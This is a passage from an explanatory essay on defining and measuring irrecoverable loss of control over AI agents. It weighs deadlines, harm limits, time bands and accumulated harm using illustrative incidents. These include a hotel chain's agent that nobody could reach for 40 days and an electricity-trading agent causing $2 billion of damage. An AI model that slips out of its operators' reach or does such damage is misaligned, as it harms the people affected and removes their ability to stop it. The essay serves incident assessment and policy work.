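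Adding up different harms also requires a common unit. To combine the eleven deaths on the Deepwater Horizon with fishermen's lost income and lung disease in dolphins, an assessor has to put a price on each. The assessor can avoid this by reporting deaths, money and environmental damage separately, but then has no single number for ranking incidents.

### Three ways to repair the definition

One fix is to keep the deadline and add a *harm limit*, such as $100 million. Another is to replace the deadline with *time bands*, such as under an hour, 1 to 24 hours, 1 to 3 days, 3 to 30 days and over 30 days. The most radical option is to drop the deadline and use accumulated harm alone. These figures are illustrative.

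| Incident | 72-hour deadline | $100 million harm limit | Time band | Accumulated harm after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity agent | Met | Exceeded | 1 to 24 hours | $2 billion |
| Hotel agent | Missed | Not exceeded | Over 30 days | $4 million |
| Chemical plant agent | Met | Exceeded | 1 to 24 hours | $201 million |

When a harm limit is added to the deadline, each of the three incidents fails only one of the two tests, and the table shows which. A rule that counts incidents failing either test therefore includes all three, while a rule that requires failing both, just as a release has to be both large and early, includes none.

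A harm limit needs less data than a full account of the damage. If the electricity agent does damage at a steady rate, it passes $100 million after 18 minutes, and an assessor can then give a final verdict without knowing the total damage. Confirming that a case stays below the limit can take much longer. The chemical plant passes the limit only after almost five years, so an assessor who reported after one year that it had stayed below would later have to correct the record. The harm limit also gives developers a second number to argue about, and they will want it as high as possible.

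Time bands are the simplest fix, because they need only the recovery time and the hold period. They separate a loss that ends on the fourth day from one that ends on the fortieth, which gives responders some reason to hurry after a deadline has passed. But they don't account for harm, so the electricity and chemical plant agents share a band with any agent that was switched off after an afternoon in which it did no damage. Each boundary also has the same fault as the original deadline, and a legal duty would still need a single trigger.

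Accumulated harm ranks the three incidents in the order most people would choose, but it is also the most demanding measure, with the same delays and disputes as a cost threshold. Its main weakness is that it no longer describes control, so an agent that nobody can reach scores zero if it does nothing. The hotel's loss looks trivial at $4 million, although nobody could stop the agent for 40 days and a similar failure in the chain's payroll system might have been ruinous. The measure also depends on luck, since the same fault at Knight Capital might have cost far less if share prices had moved in the firm's favour.

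For most purposes, a deadline with a separate harm limit is the best of these repairs. It separates whether people could stop the system from how much damage the system did, which matters because the two problems need different remedies. For example, the utility needs limits on how much its agent can trade in an hour, and the hotel chain needs a way to reach its agent's servers. The time bands are unnecessary if the assessor also publishes recovery times.

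The repairs help little if harm is hard to detect. A stolen dataset may cause no harm for years and then enable a fraud, and an agent's bad advice may do damage that no one can trace to it. An assessor who reports a low harm figure should therefore state what they looked for.

### What to call a late recovery

In ordinary English, the hotel chain's loss was never irrecoverable, because its staff recovered from it. Calling it irrecoverable could have practical effects. A court might read an insurance contract in the ordinary sense and decide that it doesn't cover the loss. Managers who heard on the fourth day that the loss was now irrecoverable might have stopped a search for the servers that was going to succeed.

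The usual defence is that the label only records a missed deadline, and a recovery on day 40 doesn't change that. If late recoveries changed the classification, the count would depend on when somebody made it. A report written on day 10 would include the hotel's loss and one written on day 50 would not, so the two wouldn't be comparable. British accountants use similarly odd wording when they write off an unpaid bill as an "irrecoverable debt" and then, if the customer pays after all, record an irrecoverable debt recovered.

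This is a good reason to keep the entry in the record, but it gives less support for calling the loss "irrecoverable". Accountants know what their term means, while most people who read about an AI incident won't know that "irrecoverable" refers only to a set period. Stating the time horizon every time, as climate scientists do, reduces the confusion, but headlines tend to leave it out.

"Unrecovered at 72 hours" is more accurate because it doesn't imply anything about whether control will or could return. But someone who reads it on day 50 may think control is still missing. The phrase also sounds mild for a loss that might end in catastrophe, and a developer might prefer it for that reason.

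A rule-maker could use "unrecovered at T" for missed deadlines and keep "irrecoverable" for losses where there is evidence that control cannot return, such as when a developer has published a model's weights. The hotel's entry could then read "unrecovered at 72 hours, recovered on day 40, $4 million of damage".
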